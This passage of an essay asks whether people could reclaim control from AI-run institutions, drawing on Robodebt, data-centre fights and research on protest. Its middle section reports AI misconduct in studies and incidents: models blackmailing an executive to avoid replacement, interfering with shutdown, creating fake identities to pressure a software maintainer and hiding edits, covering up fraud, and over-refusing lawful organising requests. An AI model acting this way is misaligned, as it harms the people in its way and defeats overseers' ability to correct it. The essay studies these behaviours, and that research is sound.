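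Saline Township, a rural community in Michigan, resisted more directly and lost. In September 2025 its board refused to rezone farmland for a data centre that OpenAI and Oracle planned to use. The developer and the landowners sued, and within weeks the township settled. It allowed the project in exchange for limits on it and money for fire services and farmland preservation. A small township could not easily afford a long lawsuit against the developer of a multibillion-dollar project. Lawsuits, which helped Australian welfare recipients, can therefore also help a company overturn a local vote.

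Companies have also made concessions before anyone forced them to. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay enough for electricity that its data centres would not raise residents' bills, and said it would not ask for local property tax breaks. These concessions are financial, and Microsoft still decides how much to build, although a town can refuse permission.

The AI industry has mostly tried to defeat its opponents on national policy. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than US$100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation and oppose those who do not. Anthropic, another AI company, instead gave US$20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports stronger safety rules. Campaign spending is a normal part of American politics, and voters can ignore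 the advertisements, so it is not suppression. But people trying to slow AI will often have less money than the companies they oppose.

OpenAI's subpoenas come closer. In 2025, during its legal battle with Elon Musk, the company demanded documents from several nonprofit groups that had criticised it. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a demand that included his private messages about a California AI safety bill. OpenAI said it wanted to find out whether Musk was behind the criticism. That may explain questions about funding, but is a weaker reason to ask for messages about a bill. The head of another group, the Midas Project, said insurers then refused to cover the group. The critics kept speaking and California passed the bill, so any attempt to intimidate them failed.

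The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. In the order, he also asked for a federal law that would replace many of them but leave most state rules on data centres in place. The exception may be there because local opposition to data centres comes from both parties' voters.

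In November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and on warnings from the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

The Robodebt claimants had a much easier case than the nonprofits. Australian law specified how officials should calculate a person's benefits, and the officials had not followed it. The nonprofits are asking a judge to use a general business law to halt the central work of some of the world's richest companies. If they won, the companies would have strong reasons to appeal and to lobby for a change in the law.

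AI companies still need building permits, electricity connections, customers, investors and staff. That gives today's opponents leverage that the Luddites mostly lacked. This leverage may not last if AI systems take over more of the work and governments come to see data centres as essential to national security.

### What made the other side give way

The table separates three possible reasons for a concession. Its judgements are rough, especially for the disputes over AI, where the outcome could still change.

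| | Did the other side need the protesters? | Could courts or voters help them? | How much would giving way cost? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luddites | Yes, in some trades | Hardly at all | A lot, for owners of new machines | Force, with some temporary wage rises |
| Swing rioters | Yes, at harvest | Hardly at all | Moderate for farmers | Force, while other people gained the vote |
| Robodebt claimants | No | Yes, mainly courts | Large refunds and political embarrassment | Retaliation, then repayment |
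| Exam pupils | Not directly | Yes, through their parents | Little for the government | Reversal in four days |
| Opponents of a data centre | Yes, for permission to build | Yes, but developers can also sue | Little if the company can build elsewhere | Mixed |
| Opponents of frontier AI | Only partly | Possibly | Enormous | Mostly political and legal opposition |

Courts and elections explain more of the difference between the English riots and the two modern disputes over automated decisions than whether the people involved were needed for work. Farmers needed the Swing rioters every summer, but the authorities still hanged some and transported hundreds. The Australian government repaid Robodebt claimants even though it did not need them to work.

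Someone who shares Duvenaud's view could reply that states accepted courts and elections only because they needed their people, and might abandon those institutions once they no longer do. Robodebt does not refute this. It shows that legal rights can protect people whom the economy does not need, but Australia still needed most of its citizens, and ignoring the Federal Court would have alarmed them.

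How much authorities stood to lose by giving way seems to have affected how quickly they did so. The concession on exam grades took four days, whereas the Australian government defended Robodebt for about three years after complaints became widespread. This fits the models of repression and concession, in which rulers choose whichever response harms them least. It also suggests that people will find it easier to correct an AI system's individual decisions than to take away its authority. Even successful protesters mostly got back what they had lost, such as money or grades, without gaining a lasting say in how institutions use automation. Holmes recommended that Australia consider creating a body to audit automated decisions, which would have gone further than restoring those losses.

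People ran the institutions in all four cases, which sometimes helped the protesters. One soldier refused to fire, some magistrates sympathised with labourers, and government lawyers wrote down that averaging was probably unlawful, which later gave investigators evidence. An automated department might have no employee like Colleen Taylor to object from inside. But people also did most of the harm. They decided to hang rioters, mislead the Ombudsman and expose a critic, and an AI system that reliably refused to break the law might have prevented the last two. Neither the Robodebt software nor the exam algorithm did anything to keep itself running once ministers decided to stop using it.

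## Tests and incidents in which AI models treated people as obstacles

The software behind Robodebt and the exam grades could only calculate. Companies now run AI models as agents, which can send emails, write code and open accounts while they work towards a goal. If a person stands in the way, an agent can ask for help, give up, or act against the person. Researchers have measured how often models act against people in invented settings, and in 2026 a few agents acted against real people.

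### Blackmail in an invented company

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models from several developers access to the emails of a fictional company. In the main scenario, the model had instructions to put American interests first, but the company had since adopted a global strategy. The model then read that an executive would replace it that afternoon with a system that shared the new strategy. Other emails showed that the executive was having an affair.

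Many models threatened to expose the affair unless the executive cancelled the replacement. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each did so in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. In a slightly altered version of the scenario, OpenAI's o3 blackmailed the executive in 9 per cent of runs and its o4-mini in 1 per cent.

When Lynch and colleagues removed both the disagreement over strategy and the threat of replacement, 15 of the 16 models hardly ever used blackmail, although they could still read about the affair. The threat of replacement alone led most models to use blackmail. In a separate scenario, a conflict of goals alone led every model to leak confidential documents to a rival company at least occasionally. In the most extreme scenario, most of the models were willing to cancel an emergency alert and leave the executive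 to die.

This comparison comes closest, of all the experiments on AI models, to testing whether reclaiming control provokes harm. The models could have blackmailed the executive in every version, but most left him alone unless he was about to remove them or their goal was at stake. In separate tests, researchers have found that some models sometimes interfere with a shutdown that would stop them from finishing a task.

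However, Lynch and colleagues gave the models few harmless ways to protect their goals and put obvious material for blackmail in the emails. The rates therefore do not measure how often an office assistant would blackmail its manager in ordinary use. The models may also have suspected a test. In one version, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent of the runs where it wrote that it was being tested.

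These models are now old, and Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. It is hard to tell how much of this would carry over to real situations. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's report on Claude Haiku 4.5, in which the company withheld its full results on an expanded version of these tests. The model had often written that it was being tested, so Anthropic did not trust that the model's good behaviour was representative.

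In Anthropic's later simulations, some agents misbehaved in ways less alarming than blackmail, such as altering records or hiding a change to some code. This behaviour could matter more to people trying to regain control of an institution, because they would need accurate records to find out what it had been doing.

### Fake accounts and a real maintainer

In July 2026 a model pressured a real person who stood in its way. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, had asked several models to break into a simulated computer network and retrieve protected data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of the 122 runs took actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations.

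Nine of the ten runs involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which AISI had run 43 times, so the model did this in about a fifth of its attempts. The tenth involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which AISI had run 35 times.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes the project accepts, and created several fake accounts to pressure one of them into approving the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

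Nobody had told Mythos 5 to deceive people. AISI concluded that it did so because it kept looking for ways to finish a difficult task. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the model to believe that no permitted solution existed, but it also deceived people in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, so the rate does not apply to ordinary use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the same conditions. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic still called the model's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty".

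The maintainer had the authority to say no, and the model tried to defeat that authority because it blocked an assigned task. This was not suppression, since the maintainer was not trying to reclaim control, but an AI-run institution could have the same reason to act against a regulator or a town council. The model failed because a person was paying attention. AISI noted that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

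### Telling the model that its target was real

During the incident, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it sincerely believed that, the incident would be weak evidence of how it treats real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by replaying the incident with a simulated internet.

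Models that work on long tasks periodically write themselves a summary of their work so far. Järviniemi and colleagues stopped the replay just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, then edited the model's summary. They inserted as many as 16 details stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and that the model was on the real internet. Mythos 5 carried on with the attack in every run they observed, even with all 16 additions.

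Once the summary contained about four of the additions, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and fell outside the task, but it attacked just as often. Most of the other models in the replays also sometimes attacked after giving the same answer, so asking a system whether it would harm protesters may be a poor way to find out.

An explicit prohibition prevented attacks much better than information did. When Järviniemi and colleagues added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12 per cent). This suggests that clear rules about what an AI-run institution may do to people could protect them more than evidence that they are being hurt. But the rule did not prevent every attack, and somebody with authority over the system would have to write it.

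Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for doubting that the maintainer was real. For example, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues found that all the clearly invalid reasons supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable. They call this a form of "motivated reasoning", probably driven by a tendency to complete tasks.

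A similar bias could be dangerous in an AI system that handles complaints. Suppose one running a housing office gets 50,000 objections to its plans and is allowed to delete automated messages. If it tended to accept whichever conclusion let it proceed, it might conclude that the objectors were bots. A second AI checking its reasoning for bad intentions might find only an apparently sensible effort to remove spam.

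### Whether newer models behave better

Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios like the original incident. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task, and the reason it usually gave in its written reasoning when it did not try.

| Model | Attempted an attack | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
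| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical difficulties |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical difficulties |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical difficulties |

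The Claude models released after Mythos 5 almost never attacked, but they were also much more likely to recognise that they were being tested. Mythos 5 considered that possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't say, then, whether the newer models have become safer or just better at spotting tests.

By contrast, the rate of attempts by OpenAI's models rose, from zero for GPT-5.5 to 32 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. This trend is uncertain too, because in 89 per cent of runs Astra stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. It may have attacked because it thought nobody could be hurt.

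GPT-5.5 never attacked, but the last column shows that this was mostly because it ran into practical difficulties or expected to. A model like that could become more dangerous as it became more capable, even if its inclinations stayed the same. Similarly, an institution that leaves its critics alone because it lacks the means to stop them could suppress them once it can.

All these scenarios came from hacking exercises, in which attacking computers is part of the job. Serious incidents seem to be much rarer across a wider range of work. After four other incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems, Anthropic searched a large collection of transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. The review found the same four incidents, all from hacking tests built by one partner, and nothing else as severe. Such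 acts were therefore rare, but few of those transcripts are likely to have contained a conflict with people, so the search doesn't show that models would behave well in one.

### An agent that attacked its critic

In February 2026, outside any test, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun offered a small improvement to Matplotlib, a popular library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The agent replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice, according to *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026).

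The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected* reports that the agent looked into Shambaugh's background before writing the post. The post accused him of "gatekeeping". In his own account, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Report 6870*, Shambaugh describes an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code.

It is unclear how independently the agent acted. Someone may have encouraged the attack, or given the agent a combative personality that made it likely, and Shambaugh did not know who ran the agent when he wrote his account. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* cautions that people have exaggerated what such agents do, and that humans posing as agents produced a lot of the activity on a social network supposedly for AI agents. A single case also cannot show how often agents retaliate when people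 turn them down.

The agent used information about Shambaugh to discredit him, as the Australian minister's office did to a critic of the welfare system. The minister's office could draw on confidential files, whereas the agent had only what it could find online and had no power over Shambaugh's income or home. A similar agent working for a welfare department could have access to confidential files and power over a person's income or home.

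### Orders to watch and punish citizens

In these cases, agents harmed people without being told to. A government that wanted to suppress people would worry instead about whether its AI would carry out the order. Human soldiers and officials sometimes refuse such orders, and a model that refused could provide a similar check.

*The Dictatorship Eval* (March 2026), by the political scientist Andrew Hall, tested five models on 138 authoritarian requests, such as helping to build a mass surveillance system or finding and targeting a company's critics. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every request made openly, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them. Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80 per cent.

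The differences between models largely disappeared when Hall asked for routine work on software that already had an authoritarian purpose. All five models complied with almost every such request, although the code made its purpose fairly obvious and a model occasionally flagged a concern. GPT-5.4, for example, fixed a bug in a database of citizens' social credit scores without questioning the database's purpose. Hall used AI models to score the answers and had not yet checked the scores against human judgements, but scoring errors could not easily explain such a large gap.

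This is a serious weakness because most of the work of repression is routine, such as repairing camera software, merging lists of names and speeding up searches. Human clerks also do such work without asking questions, but over the years they learn what their office does, and a few object, as Colleen Taylor did over Robodebt. An AI agent that sees one file for ten minutes has much less chance to learn this.

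Refusals also protect people less when a ruler can choose between models. A government can't quickly replace an army that won't fire on a crowd, but if Claude refused to identify protesters, the government could use DeepSeek's model, which it can run on its own computers. So people's protection may depend more on the most obedient model that can do the job than on the average model. Hall also points out that his tests can't show what governments or AI companies could do with special access. Someone who could retrain a model might remove its refusals.

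Models can also side with an employer over its victims. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested agents whose work for a company conflicted with ethical norms and found, in the words of its full title, that they "explicitly cover up fraud and violent crime". These agents did harm by staying loyal to the company, unlike those Lynch and colleagues had studied, which turned against their employers. Making models more obedient would reduce the risk that they turn against an employer, but could make them more likely to cover up its crimes.

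### Refusing to help people organise

A refusal can also hinder people who want to resist. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked ten models for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, such as writing a statement or organising a petition. They changed only the place names in each request, so that it concerned China, a foreign democracy or an invented country.

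The four main Chinese models refused 86 per cent of the English-language requests about China and 24 per cent of the same requests about a foreign democracy. The four American models refused 23 per cent of the requests about China and none about the foreign democracy. When Liu and colleagues asked Kimi, a Chinese model, for help with a petition in a Canadian city, it produced a detailed plan. When they changed the city to a Chinese one, it refused and pointed them to official channels.

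The Chinese models' refusals depended more on whether a request involved organising people than on whether it criticised the government. They refused 60 per cent of requests to mobilise other people, compared with 33 per cent of those that only expressed an opinion. They even refused 54 per cent of requests to organise in support of the government. This fits earlier research, which found that Chinese censors care most about whether a message could bring people together. American models showed the same pattern more weakly, refusing 15 per cent of mobilising requests and almost none of the others.

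The experiment can't show whether regulation caused these refusals, since Chinese and American models also differ in their training data and developers' choices. The gap in refusals between requests about China and requests about other places was also much smaller when Liu and colleagues asked in Chinese. This is partly because the models more often evaded the task without openly refusing it, doing so in 23 per cent of answers to political requests in Chinese, compared with 2 per cent in English. Someone planning a petition might not realise that the model had evaded the request.

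Models built outside China can also protect repressive governments from criticism. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten commercial models for material critical of governments and leaders. The models were more than twice as likely to refuse when the target was a repressive government. Nicolas Suzor's *An Export We Don't Want* lists the repressive countries as Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. People in freer countries who use the same models to criticise those governments may get the same refusals.

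General caution could produce a similar result without any political aim. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) found that models trained for safety routinely refuse to help people get round rules, even when the rules are deeply unjust or come from an illegitimate authority. People trying to reclaim control from a government with such rules would often have to break them.

These findings give some support to Duvenaud's prediction that governments will leave civilians with AI that won't help them organise. Some widely used models already restrict such help, and people can encounter these restrictions before a protest begins. But the restrictions are far from complete. People can still organise without AI or, if the government allows it, use a more helpful model.

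### From single agents to institutions

Most of these tests involved one model, one task and one person in the way. An AI-run ministry would contain many models that check, instruct and compete with one another, and they would deal with millions of people. If Großmann is right that a system can behave badly even when each of its parts behaves well, testing the models one at a time would not show how the ministry would behave.

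In AISI's incident, agents cooperated on a small scale even though AISI had run them separately and had not asked them to work together. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found those accounts and used them. This makes it harder to assume that many copies of a model would act as checks on one another.

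In *Artificial Leviathan* (2024), Dai and colleagues let language model agents compete for food and land in a simulated world. The agents robbed one another at first, then submitted to a single ruler and began to cooperate peacefully. This shows that models can reproduce a familiar story about how governments arise, which was probably in their training data. Because the ruler's subjects were also models, the simulation provides little evidence about how a government of models would treat people.

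Scale could make even a low rate of misconduct serious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an automated welfare agency handles a million disputes a year and its agents act against the claimant in one of every thousand. They would harm 1,000 people a year, and if they did this mostly to the most persistent complainants, they could remove much of a movement's leadership without anyone deciding to suppress it. A human agency might harm as many people, but its officials would vary in their behavior and some might protect the complainants, while copies of one model would share the same weakness. The developer could also correct every copy at once, if someone noticed the pattern and still had the authority to order the change.

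The tests also counted harmful acts but not compromises, so they can't show whether models would rather bargain with people than fight them. A more informative experiment would put a group of models in charge of a simulated city, have residents demand some of their powers back, and record whether the models gave way, bargained, ignored the residents or tried to stop them. It would need to vary how much the models' goals depended on those powers, because an institution might readily return control of the parks but resist giving up control of its own budget.

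## Whether fear of suppression leads people to resist early or to give in

Fear of suppression could keep people from starting a movement to reclaim control from an AI-run institution, which would then have nothing to suppress. But fear could also make people act early, while they still have votes and jobs to bargain with. The closest evidence is research on how people respond to repression by human governments.

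### How fear affects the decision to protest

Young (2019), in *The Psychology of State Repression*, ran an experiment with 671 opposition supporters in Zimbabwe, where the ruling party has used violence against its opponents for decades. Randomly chosen participants did an exercise that made them mildly afraid, and the rest did a neutral one. The frightened participants were much less willing to dissent, both in their answers to hypothetical questions and in a behavioural measure. They also became less willing to take risks and more pessimistic about the factors they would weigh in deciding whether to protest.

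The exercise didn't make protest more dangerous, so fear alone caused the difference. A government could therefore discourage protest by frightening people, without getting better at catching protesters. Warnings about AI might have a similar effect. Someone who reads that drones will crush every future uprising may lose interest in signing a petition today, although signing it is as safe as before.

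### When repression provokes more protest

Real repression also makes people angry. Researchers surveyed 219 to 242 mostly urban Zimbabweans by phone in each of five rounds around the July 2018 election. Two days after the vote, soldiers fired on unarmed protesters and bystanders, killing seven people. Arrests, beatings and abductions followed.

People who did not support the ruling party became more willing to protest if they had seen or heard about political violence or intimidation in their own community. Their willingness rose by 0.54 points on a four-point scale, a large increase given that the average was 0.75 among people who had encountered neither protest nor repression. They also reported more anger and warmer feelings towards the opposition.

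The effect had disappeared by the next round of calls, whereas people who had seen their neighbours dissent remained more willing to protest several weeks later. The survey recorded only intentions, because asking people whether they had protested could have endangered them. Zimbabwe's government stayed in power and kept repressing its opponents.

These results are compatible with Young's experiment. The exercise produced fear without giving anyone a new reason to be angry, while the violence of 2018 produced both fear and anger, and anger seems to have had the stronger effect for a time. The election had also left people unsure how strong the government was. Fear might have had the stronger effect if the government had looked unbeatable or had killed on a much larger scale.

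Repression had this effect when it happened nearby, where people could see it or hear about it from neighbours. AI could make repression much less visible. If a system closes an organiser's bank account and shows her posts to fewer people, her neighbours may never find out. That would frighten fewer people than a beating, but it would also anger fewer and might stop her just as well.

### How often campaigns succeed

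Fear is easier to overcome when people think they can win. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth (2020) counted 628 campaigns between 1900 and 2019 that tried to remove a national leader or win territorial independence. Of the 565 that had ended, about 51 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns and 26 per cent of the violent ones succeeded, meaning they achieved their goal within a year of their peak.

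Campaigns have since become much less likely to succeed. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 65 per cent of the time in the 1990s but less than 34 per cent after 2010, when violent campaigns succeeded only 8 per cent of the time. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) still put the nonviolent rate below 34 per cent. The Nonviolent Action Lab, which Chenoweth directs, says that about 90 per cent of movements demanding democracy have been defeated since 2010.

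In 2020 Chenoweth mainly blamed changes in the campaigns themselves. Peak participation in nonviolent campaigns averaged 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s but only 1.3 per cent after 2010. By 2025, according to Harvard Magazine, Chenoweth also emphasised that fewer regime supporters, especially in the security forces, were changing sides.

In Serbia in 2000, police ignored an order to fire on a crowd, and some later said they thought they had seen a friend or cousin in it. Governments have since trained their forces to resist such feelings, purged officers whose loyalty they doubted, and borrowed troops from abroad. These measures are meant to stop human forces from refusing orders, a problem that automated forces would solve more completely. The success rate of popular resistance in the 1990s is therefore a poor guide to what people could achieve against an automated state.

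Researchers also dispute the claim that peaceful campaigns do better than violent ones, which Chenoweth and Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) made famous. Crabtree and Holbein's *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* (2026) found that the book had misreported some results and that others changed with modest, reasonable adjustments to the statistical models. The paper concluded that the data give no clear basis for saying that peaceful campaigns are substantially more effective, though it found no evidence that peaceful methods backfire.

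Chenoweth and Stephan published corrected tables in April 2026, and Chenoweth's *Data Projects* lists a paper from that August in which the two defend the evidence as "surprisingly strong". Dworschak (2023) reproduced the book's results in *Civil resistance in the streetlight* but warned that researchers may have overlooked some campaigns. If governments crushed many peaceful movements before outsiders noticed them, peaceful resistance would look more successful than it was. This dispute is about how peaceful resistance compares with violence, so it gives little reason to doubt that the fall since 2010 is real.

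### Opposition that nobody can see

People who seem to accept a government may be hiding their opposition to it, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. They say in public what seems safe, so each underestimates how many others privately agree. If something persuades a few more to speak, others discover that they are not alone, and a movement can appear within days.

Suppose 40 people in a town openly want to take the electricity grid back from an AI operator, and another 660 agree but will say so only once 50 people have. The town appears to have only 40 opponents, but if ten of the silent ones speak up for any reason, the other 650 will soon follow. As in Granovetter's model of riots, open opposition can grow without anyone changing their opinion, because people decide whether to come forward based on how many others already have.

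Chenoweth points out that many regimes, including Omar al-Bashir's in Sudan, seem immovable until a movement topples them, and observers then decide they were weak all along. A lack of protest against AI-run institutions would therefore be poor evidence that people had accepted them. It would also be poor evidence of hidden opposition, because people who are content don't protest either.

Rulers also have difficulty knowing how many people oppose them, which may lead some to repress people as a precaution. AI could help rulers more than it helps their opponents. A system that read everyone's private messages might show its operator that 700 people were opposed, while each of the 660 who had stayed silent still believed that almost nobody agreed with them. A secret ballot, by contrast, shows everyone the total without exposing anyone. People who want to know how much support they have would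 therefore do best to hold a vote while the result can still take effect.

### Resignation among people who build AI

Telling a pollster that AI should slow down takes much less commitment than acting on that opinion. The lawsuits and the campaigns against data centres show that some people will act. But others who dislike where AI is heading, including some of the people building it, have concluded that nobody can change it.

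Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes a conversation with a developer at one of the large AI companies who expected a superintelligent AI to rule humanity permanently. The developer said this was not his preferred outcome, but that nobody could now stop superintelligence and he saw no alternative once it arrived. He most feared that everyone might die, and he thought being ruled was much better than that.

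After three weeks in San Francisco, Teslo found that this way of thinking was not unusual. Many people there see "handover", in which humanity survives but entrusts its future to AI, as one of the better outcomes. A few say they would accept human extinction if something better replaced humanity. One writer's impressions of one city can't show how common these views are, even among developers.

The developer's resignation is different from consent, since he would have preferred something else. He feels powerless even though AI companies still depend on people like him. If he and many of his colleagues refused to build a system that would rule humanity, their employer would have a serious problem. Each of them may assume that the others would carry on, which is the kind of mistake Kuran describes.

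Resignation can be temporary. Daniel Hunter, an activist who trains Americans in civil resistance, told Harvard Magazine that people living under authoritarian rule tend to think, "Me on my own, what can I do?" He often has to persuade them that anything is possible before he can teach them any methods. He estimated that he and other trainers had reached 20,000 people in the first few months of 2025. Those people were worried about their government rather than AI, but the example suggests that people who feel powerless can still organise if somebody offers them a way to do it.

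### Acting while people are still needed

Kulveit and colleagues believe people can still intervene, and researchers have told CBS News that preparation should start now. The best argument for acting early is that people become less able to resist as AI replaces them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures such as requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI systems may own, and speeding up democratic processes.

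The history of democracies also gives people a reason to act early. In a study cited by Harvard Magazine, nearly 70 per cent of 96 episodes of democratic erosion between 1900 and 2019 ended in full authoritarian rule. Most of the countries that became authoritarian eventually recovered, especially in the past 30 years, but they did so while their rulers still needed human workers and soldiers. Recovery might not be possible in a fully automated state.

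The main objection is that early measures may not last. Kulveit and colleagues accept that limits on AI would probably be "stopgaps". The more money a limit stops companies from making, the more they gain by getting round it. If only some countries adopted limits, the countries whose people had the least influence might end up with the strongest economies. A stopgap could still be worth having if people used the time to build something more durable.

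*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* proposes, more specifically, that governments tax the use of AI models, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. At a rate of 10 per cent, a company that billed a customer $1 would owe 10 cents. The country where the customer used the model would get the money, so countries without AI companies of their own would benefit too. The paper recommends that governments pass the tax before they lose their incentive to look after their citizens.

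The United States and China could try to block a token tax, since they control most of the AI supply chain. The United States has threatened tariffs over European taxes on digital services. The token tax paper argues that a group of countries would be harder to pressure than a single country, and notes that the European Union passed its AI Act despite American opposition.

The paper is less consistent about timing. To avoid discouraging innovation, it also suggests that the tax might apply only once AI had begun to transform the economy, when governments might need their citizens much less. Governments could pass the law early and have it take effect automatically later, but their successors could repeal it. The tax could also push a country towards becoming a rentier state.

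### Settling before power shifts

People could negotiate over the change while they still have something to offer, instead of trying to stop it. They can ask for the most when they are strongest, and a settlement would spare both sides the losses of a fight. Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give AI systems legal rights is one version of this, but people could also bargain with companies and governments. Large protests have led to negotiations before. According to Chenoweth, protests in Chile in 2019 forced the government into long talks over its fiscal policies.

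The stronger side could later break an agreement. People could reduce that risk by insisting on receiving concessions at the start. A company that urgently needs its engineers might give them seats on its board this year, which would be worth more than a promise to consult them in ten years. But a board can remove its members, and a government with automated police could confiscate whatever people had received.

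It is also unclear who would negotiate. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that could represent people's interests faithfully and keep up with faster-moving institutions. These delegates would help only if governments let civilians have capable AI, and Duvenaud doubts they would. Hidden opposition would also weaken any negotiator. In the town with 40 open opponents and 660 silent ones, the operator would probably offer only enough to satisfy the 40.

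### Accepting a comfortable loss of control

If people expect to lose, resisting could ruin a tolerable life and gain them nothing. A comfortable population with no influence might keep its homes and incomes as long as it caused no trouble. After a failed revolt, the authorities could imprison thousands of people and have a reason to watch everyone else. This is a serious argument for giving in, particularly late in the process, when a revolt has little chance of success.

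Others argue that handing over control would be good in itself. Teslo reports that the essayist Scott Alexander would let a godlike AI decide humanity's direction if people had first satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned. Teslo replies that it is unclear how anyone could establish this, and asks where the consent of most of humanity would come from. Alexander's condition is also a reason not to give up control early, because people checking whether an AI deserves trust need to be able to refuse it if it doesn't.

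The argument from comfort holds only if the comfort lasts. Duvenaud expects that land or energy would eventually become scarce and that people without influence would lose their share. People who had accepted their position would then have to resist when they were weakest, or not at all. But if AI-run institutions remained generous for centuries, someone who cared little about political influence might reasonably give in rather than face even a small risk of a crackdown.

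### Whether early lawful resistance is safer than late revolt

Governments treat peaceful campaigns less brutally than armed ones. Peace Science Digest reports that mass killings occurred in 23 per cent of nonviolent campaigns and 68 per cent of violent ones between 1955 and 2013. Chenoweth and Shay also found far fewer deaths per head in nonviolent campaigns in *Updating nonviolent campaigns*. Part of the difference may arise because people are more likely to take up arms against governments that are already killing them.

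Peaceful methods do not guarantee safety. Among nonviolent campaigns since 2007, 92 per cent faced at least some lethal violence, up from 80 per cent between 1900 and 2006. But these campaigns sought to bring down governments or win independence. The figures do not include people who ask for much less, such as those who sue a ministry or vote for limits on AI. The Robodebt claimants faced retaliation from a minister's office, but no lethal violence.

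A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how the timing matters. Suppose people value keeping control at 100, a comfortable life without influence at 60, destitution at 10 and suppression at 0. If people who give in have an even chance of staying comfortable and otherwise become destitute, giving in is worth 35. People who resist and fail are either suppressed or left in the same position as those who gave in.

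| | Chance of success | Chance of suppression after failure | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiesce | None | None | 35 |
| Resist early | 40% | 20% | 57 |
| Resist late | 5% | 80% | 12 |

With these numbers, people should resist early, but give in if they miss that opportunity. Early resistance is the better choice if it has at least a 10 per cent chance of success. If every failed attempt led to suppression, early resistance would need a 35 per cent chance. Someone who valued the comfortable life at 90 and was sure it would last would need a 64 per cent chance, even if only a fifth of failures led to suppression.

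### Whether early pressure could bring suppression forward

The calculation assumes that early resistance does not make the authorities prepare for later resistance, but there is evidence that it can. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese local governments bought more facial recognition technology after unrest. Chenoweth thinks governments elsewhere have learned from the success of past movements and now take peaceful campaigns more seriously, infiltrating them and provoking them into violence before they have wide support. A government frightened by a general strike might replace its workers and police with machines sooner than it had planned.

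However, early suppression would face more obstacles. Courts might still strike it down, and human soldiers might still refuse to carry it out. People would also be more likely to see it happening to their neighbours, which in Zimbabwe made people temporarily more willing to protest. Waiting quietly would avoid provoking the authorities, but competition would still push the authorities to automate.

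The danger therefore depends partly on what the pressure achieves. The models of conflict suggest that empty threats would alarm the authorities without weakening them. A law that kept automated weapons out of police forces would make a later crackdown harder, even if the movement that got it passed then broke up. The law would need to pass before the police had those weapons.

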